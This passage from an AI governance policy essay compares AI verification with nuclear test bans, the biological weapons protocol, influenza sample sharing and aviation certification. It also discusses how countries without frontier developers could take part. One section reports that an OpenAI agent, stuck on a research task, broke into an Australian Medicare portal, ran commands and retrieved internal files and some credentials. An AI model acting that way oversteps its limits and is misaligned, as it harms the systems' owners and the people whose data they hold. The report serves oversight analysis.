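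American analysts applied a correction but disagreed about its size, and many seismologists thought it was too small. In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, but the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that the measurements were consistent with Soviet compliance.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The teams compared seismic estimates with readings from cables buried near the explosion. Bucknall and colleagues note that the experiment helped arms control agreements to progress. In 1990 the two governments agreed on new verification rules, and the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty came into force that December. Earlier measurements had already answered most of the scientific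 question, but foreign scientists' access to the test sites depended on Reagan and Gorbachev, who both wanted an agreement.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty followed in 1996. Its monitoring system, which built on the Group of Scientific Experts' trials, was planned to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories. It detects waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and collects radioactive particles. The system detected all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which was probably smaller than one kiloton. Yet the treaty has not come into force, because the United States, China and several other countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it, so nobody can use its provisions for on-site inspections. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999 partly because of doubts about whether America could maintain its weapons without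 testing them, which better monitoring instruments could not resolve.

### Why the biological weapons protocol failed

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, prohibits countries from developing or keeping biological weapons but has no inspection system. In 1992 and 1993, government experts examined 21 possible measures for checking compliance, including declarations, satellite images, interviews and sampling in laboratories. They found that no single measure could reliably distinguish banned work from permitted work, but some combinations could increase confidence that countries were complying.

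Negotiations on a protocol began in 1995. The 2001 draft ran to about 210 pages and would have required countries to declare certain facilities and accept visits, some chosen at random. It would also have allowed an international team to investigate specific suspicions.

On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. Its ambassador argued that the inspections would not catch a determined violator but would put national security and companies' trade secrets at risk. American drug companies had lobbied against some of the visits, and other governments also had objections. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the review conference adjourned without an agreement. Since then, no international body has had the power to carry out routine inspections under the convention.

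The American argument had a technical basis. A fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, and its operator can clean it before inspectors arrive. But the experts had found that verification had some value. It was a political judgement whether a moderate gain in confidence was worth exposing secrets. Most of the other negotiating countries were willing to continue.

### Which case AI resembles

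For now, large training runs resemble nuclear tests in some respects. They need thousands of scarce chips and a lot of electricity, and a treaty can set a numerical limit on them. Shared measurements can also settle the technical disputes. The United States and China could hold their own joint verification experiment, in which each carries out a training run of known size and lets the other estimate it with agreed instruments. They could use a harmless model, and both would learn how large their errors and false alarm rates are.

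A nuclear explosion sends out seismic waves that cross borders, so a country can detect its neighbours' tests from its own territory. An AI training run produces no such signal, so the instruments would have to be inside the monitored country's most valuable buildings. That would be much more like the on-site inspections Khrushchev refused than like seismic monitoring.

In other ways AI is more like biology. The same data centre can train a medical model or a hacking agent, just as the same fermenter can serve a vaccine factory or a weapons programme. In both fields, companies own most of the facilities and have trade secrets to protect. Someone who steals a model can copy it, much as someone who steals a sample of a bacterium can grow more. Running a hacking model privately on a few chips would probably be as hard to detect as working with a dangerous bacterium in a small laboratory.

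However, compliance is easier to check in AI than in biology in two respects. Advanced chips come from very few factories, while thousands of companies and universities have fermenters. Confidential computing could also let an inspector test an encrypted model without seeing it, whereas an inspector who walks through a vaccine plant can't avoid seeing the plant. If the technology becomes secure enough, it would resolve much of the American objection of 2001. Some AI developers have also offered to admit outside evaluators, which American drug companies never did for the protocol.

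A limit on large training runs is therefore closer to the nuclear case, while a rule about how governments use existing models is closer to the biological one. The cyber test has elements of both, because inspectors could find a large untested training run more easily than a small untested use.

The resemblance to nuclear tests will also weaken with time. If the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today will take about 160 in four years, even without better chips. Baker and colleagues accept that states can't prevent violations of a fixed limit indefinitely, so they want verification to concentrate on the newest abilities, giving governments time to prepare defences before those abilities spread. But Harack and colleagues consider five years of serious effort necessary, which is longer than the four years in this example.

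## Including countries that do not build frontier models

Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate and no large training cluster for inspectors to visit. Their governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders, choose which AI services to buy, download open-weight models and vote at the UN. They can't decide what a company in California trains, and few could assess on their own whether the resulting model is dangerous.

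American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and those of all other countries together 13, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Those other countries together have about a tenth of the computing power in the largest AI clusters. The panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, also lack the expertise to assess frontier models. For the cyber test, this shortage of experts probably matters more than the shortage of computing power, because testing a model takes much less computation than training one. The panel also cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, that take no part in the main discussions on governing AI.

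Language is another gap. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and the panel reports an estimate that over 1,000 of them have the data and the social and digital foundations to be meaningfully included in AI. Developers and testers cover only a small fraction. Models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little machine-readable text, and a tester in London may not think of the frauds that matter elsewhere, such as a mobile-payment scam in a local East African language. Language also matters in many cyberattacks because they start with a message that tricks an employee into giving away a password, although breaking into a server depends little on language.

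Open-weight models are attractive to countries that do not build frontier models because these countries can use them while keeping sensitive data at home, and no foreign company can cut off their access. A strict rule against releasing such models would therefore limit these benefits, even though none of these countries' own companies would have to change a release.

### The Medicare breach

Australia is much better placed than most of these countries. It has an AI safety institute, takes part in the Network's joint tests and shares intelligence with the United States. Still, when an OpenAI agent broke into one of its government websites in June 2026, the government didn't find out until September.

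According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of OpenAI's statement, the agent's task was to research public spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. When the agent had trouble finding the figures, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, where it ran commands and retrieved internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records.

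Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident while reviewing old training and test runs | 54 |
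| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days. It may not have known about the breach for the first 54, but it then took another 29 to send an email. Australia was at fault for the last nine days, and a staffed contact point would have avoided most of that delay.

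*Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the intrusion. Australia therefore relied on OpenAI for both the news of the breach and an explanation of it. OpenAI's email said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials (passwords or keys), whereas its public statement of 28 September said the model had retrieved some. OpenAI may have learned more in between, but the Australians had been working from the email. In the public statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026), the company apologised and offered to help develop ways for developers and governments to disclose such incidents.

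A test before the model's first connection to the internet might have prevented at least some of this, but a test required before release would not have, because OpenAI had no plan to release the model.

On 10 November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator. It could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The AI Safety Institute would assess the models. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that these only ask officials to consider reporting deadlines. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the qualified testers would come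 from.

Developers have a commercial reason to obey Australia's regulator because the country has 27 million mostly well-off people. If Malawi threatened the same penalties, a developer could stop offering its products there and lose very little. The developer's agents could still reach Malawian websites after it left the market.

### What these governments ask for

At the UN's Global Dialogue in July, the co-chairs saw agreement that countries need to build capacity, not just get access to AI, according to UN ODET. Capacity means computing power, skills, working institutions and sustained investment.

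The day after the dialogue, 180 people met in Geneva to discuss similar questions. Only 19 represented governments, so the group's demands are mainly those of civil society, foundations and researchers. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports that they called financing the "largest and least-discussed dimension of the AI divide". They also wanted AI that countries can run in their own languages and safety expertise that is not concentrated in the West. They complained that nobody could see how contributions to such meetings affected the outcome.

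One session criticised safety research for concentrating on what frontier models can do and neglecting the conditions in which people use them. This is a fair criticism of the cyber test, because its score measures only how well a model attacks a simulated network. The damage to a hospital in Lusaka also depends on whether anyone there installs updates or notices an intruder.

Governments with these priorities have little reason to join an agreement that deals only with catastrophic risk. Suppose such an agreement reduces the danger to Zambia, a benefit worth 10, and joining means giving up diplomats' time and the use of some open-weight models, together worth 1. If the United States and China comply with the agreement, Zambia gets 10 by staying out and 9 by joining. It will join only if members also receive something worth more than 1 that outsiders do not.

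The founders might then decide to proceed without Zambia, but they could not leave out every country in its position. Some host large data centres for foreign companies, and developers could move prohibited work to any that stayed out. A country that is attacked may also have the only record of what the agent did on its network.

### Whether development aims crowd out safety

People who want a narrow agreement worry that development aims will come to dominate it. Their best evidence is the AI summits, where testing became a minor topic as the agenda and the number of signatories grew. Development aims could also increase the danger if they include providing computing clusters, which can also be used to train hacking models.

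The summit declarations promised both development and safety but didn't make either depend on the other, so a government that did nothing about testing lost no benefits. The Montreal Protocol's fund, by contrast, put its money towards what the treaty required. A fund for the cyber test could likewise pay for testers' salaries, incident desks and urgent software repairs. It would leave schools, electricity and general computing power to other programmes.

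The worry is therefore justified for broad declarations, but much less so for an agreement that pays members to carry out its safety duties. But such a fund covers only a small part of what these governments want. A minister whose capital has daily power cuts may not see the salaries of three AI testers as enough reason to join a treaty.

### Influenza samples and vaccines

Public health has a precedent for exchanging safety information for benefits. Influenza viruses change constantly, so vaccine makers need fresh samples. From 1952, national laboratories sent samples to a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO), which passed them on to companies without asking for anything in return.

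By late 2006 Indonesia had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country. Its government learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian virus sample without its permission. Indonesia had no claim to that vaccine, and in a pandemic the rich countries that had placed advance orders would have received it first. From the start of 2007 its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, withheld virus samples.

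Her refusal put other countries at risk, because foreign laboratories could no longer check whether the Indonesian virus had started to spread more easily between people. But she was right about the vaccines. When another strain of influenza caused a pandemic in 2009, rich countries bought most of the early supply, and donated doses reached many poorer countries only after the pandemic had peaked.

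In May 2011, after four years of negotiations, WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. It works like this:

1. Countries send samples of influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic to the WHO's laboratory network.
2. A vaccine maker that wants the samples signs a contract with the WHO and picks at least two commitments from a list. It can, for example, donate about 10% of the vaccine it produces during a pandemic, reserve about 10% for the WHO at an affordable price, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries.
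3. Companies that use the network also pay half of its running costs, about $28 million a year. Most of the money goes to preparing poorer countries for a pandemic.

The framework's contracts bind the companies even though the framework is not a treaty. Companies sign because they need the samples. That need is weakening because a company can now design a vaccine from a virus's genetic sequence, which it may find in a public database without signing a contract. The framework also covers only influenza, so it did not apply to Covid-19.

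The WHO Pandemic Agreement of May 2025 is meant to extend the exchange to other diseases. Participating manufacturers would make about 20% of their production available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. However, governments left the details to an annex, which they need to finish before they can sign and ratify the agreement (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026).

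The annex was due in May 2026 and still isn't finished. In September, delegates were discussing which pathogens it should cover, whether to exclude influenza, and which laboratories and sequence databases should take part (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November, and the co-chair said there had been significant progress. Three more rounds will follow between January and March, and the new target is May 2027 (Boursorama, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*, 2026). Since adopting the principle, governments have spent another year and a half bargaining over how much each side gives.

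### A similar exchange for AI

An agreement on cyber tests could offer countries without frontier developers something like this:

| The country provides | The country receives |
|---|---|
| Incident reports and network logs in a common format | Notice within a day when a developer learns that its model has entered the country's systems |
| Test tasks in its own languages and for local services, such as mobile payments | Training for its testers and the full results of tests that use its tasks |
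| Access for inspectors to large data centres on its territory | Software repairs before a model that can exploit the flaws is released, and strong models for its own defence |

The main weakness is that most of these countries have less to withhold than Indonesia did. Vaccine makers needed Indonesia's help to get its virus, but in the Medicare case OpenAI had the logs and Australia did not know there had been an incident. A government that withheld its incident reports would mostly harm its own networks. Developers can also collect text in many languages from the internet, much as vaccine makers can download a genetic sequence. Access to data centres is worth more, but that helps the United Arab Emirates far more than Malawi.

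Early warnings create their own risk, because a government that learns of an unrepaired flaw can exploit it or leak it. If 150 governments receive a warning and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 78%, compared with about 10% for ten governments. Sending the repair without an explanation would be safer, but a skilled attacker can often work out the flaw from the repair, so countries would still have to install it quickly.

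These countries might also doubt that their access to models would last. A developer or its government can switch off access overnight, whereas a vaccine can't be taken back once it has been injected. The UN panel expects national security concerns to limit access to the most powerful models.

Finally, the companies that would have to deliver most of the benefits are American. The US government took no part in the final negotiations on the Pandemic Agreement, and it opposes putting international duties on its AI developers. The exchange might have to start with voluntary contracts with individual developers. OpenAI's offer to Australia suggests that at least one developer would discuss the duty to give notice.

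### Relying on another country's tests

A country that can't test frontier models could accept the results of one that can, as countries have done in aviation for decades. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries recognise one another's certificates that an aircraft is fit to fly, provided the issuing country meets agreed minimum standards. The manufacturer's home regulator examines a new design in detail, and other regulators check selected points or accept its approval. The home regulator must also tell them about safety problems that appear later. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its aviation.

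The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. The aircraft's software could push its nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

China grounded the 737 MAX the day after its second crash. On 12 March 2019 the FAA said it saw no basis for doing the same. When it reversed that decision on 13 March, 51 other regulators had already grounded the aircraft. Most of them had not analysed the software. They acted because a new aircraft had crashed twice in similar ways in less than five months, and they could act because each had kept the legal power to close its own airspace. European regulators then ran their own test flights and cleared the aircraft in January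 2021, ten weeks after the FAA.

The approvals of the 737 MAX before its crashes also show a danger of relying on other countries' checks. Dozens of regulators had accepted the plane, but they relied largely on the FAA's work, which relied partly on Boeing's. Tests of AI models would carry the same risk, since a government that only reads another's report adds no independent check.

A government that wanted to rely on foreign cyber tests could ask for terms like those in aviation. Under such terms, it would get the full report and any later findings, someone would audit the testers, and it could still refuse the model. AI has no agreed minimum standard for such tests yet, and the American benchmark is classified, so for now other governments would have to accept the testers' conclusion without seeing the full report.

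The right to refuse is also weaker than in aviation. A regulator can keep a 737 MAX out of its airspace and can probably block an AI company's service, but it can't stop people from using a model they have already downloaded or shut down an agent that attacks from a server abroad. It also can't count on a warning as obvious as a crash. Australia's own systems, for example, did not detect the Medicare breach.

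### A shared institute or a seat at the tests

Countries could also pool their money. If a useful institute needs 30 specialists at $150,000 a year each (a guess), it costs $4.5 million a year. Ten countries could run it for $450,000 each, which would pay for only three specialists in a country working alone. The UN panel suggests regional AI safety institutes and secondments of technical staff. The EU's AI Office is already something similar. It took part in the Network's tests of hacking agents on behalf of 27 countries, most of which have no frontier developer.

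In 2007 Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda pooled their aviation expertise by setting up a joint safety agency in Entebbe. The agency harmonises their rules and helps them share inspectors, while each national authority keeps the power to issue certificates. A shared AI institute could likewise advise all its members and leave decisions to each of them. It would still need developers to grant it access, and its members would have to agree on where to put it and whose languages to test first.

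Joint exercises are the cheapest way to take part. Kenya, a founding member of the Network, joined the multilingual tests. It needed translators and reviewers but no large computing budget, and it helped work out how testers should judge answers in other languages.

| Way to take part | What the country needs | What it gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared regional institute | A share of the budget and a few specialists | Its own tests on subjects the region chooses | Slow to set up, and developers may refuse access |
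| Reliance on another country's tests | A few people who can understand the reports | Results for the newest models, if the other country shares them | It repeats the other country's mistakes |
| Seat in joint exercises | Translators, reviewers and some technical staff | Experience and a say in the methods | No early access to new models |

Most countries would do best to start with the joint exercises. Participants can judge the quality of other people's reports and could later staff a regional institute. Australia would not have learned of the Medicare breach any sooner through any of the three options. It had its own institute and a seat in the joint exercises, but no agreement required OpenAI or the US government to notify it. A duty to notify costs far less than an institute, and it would help even a country with no AI testers, provided someone there reads the notifications.
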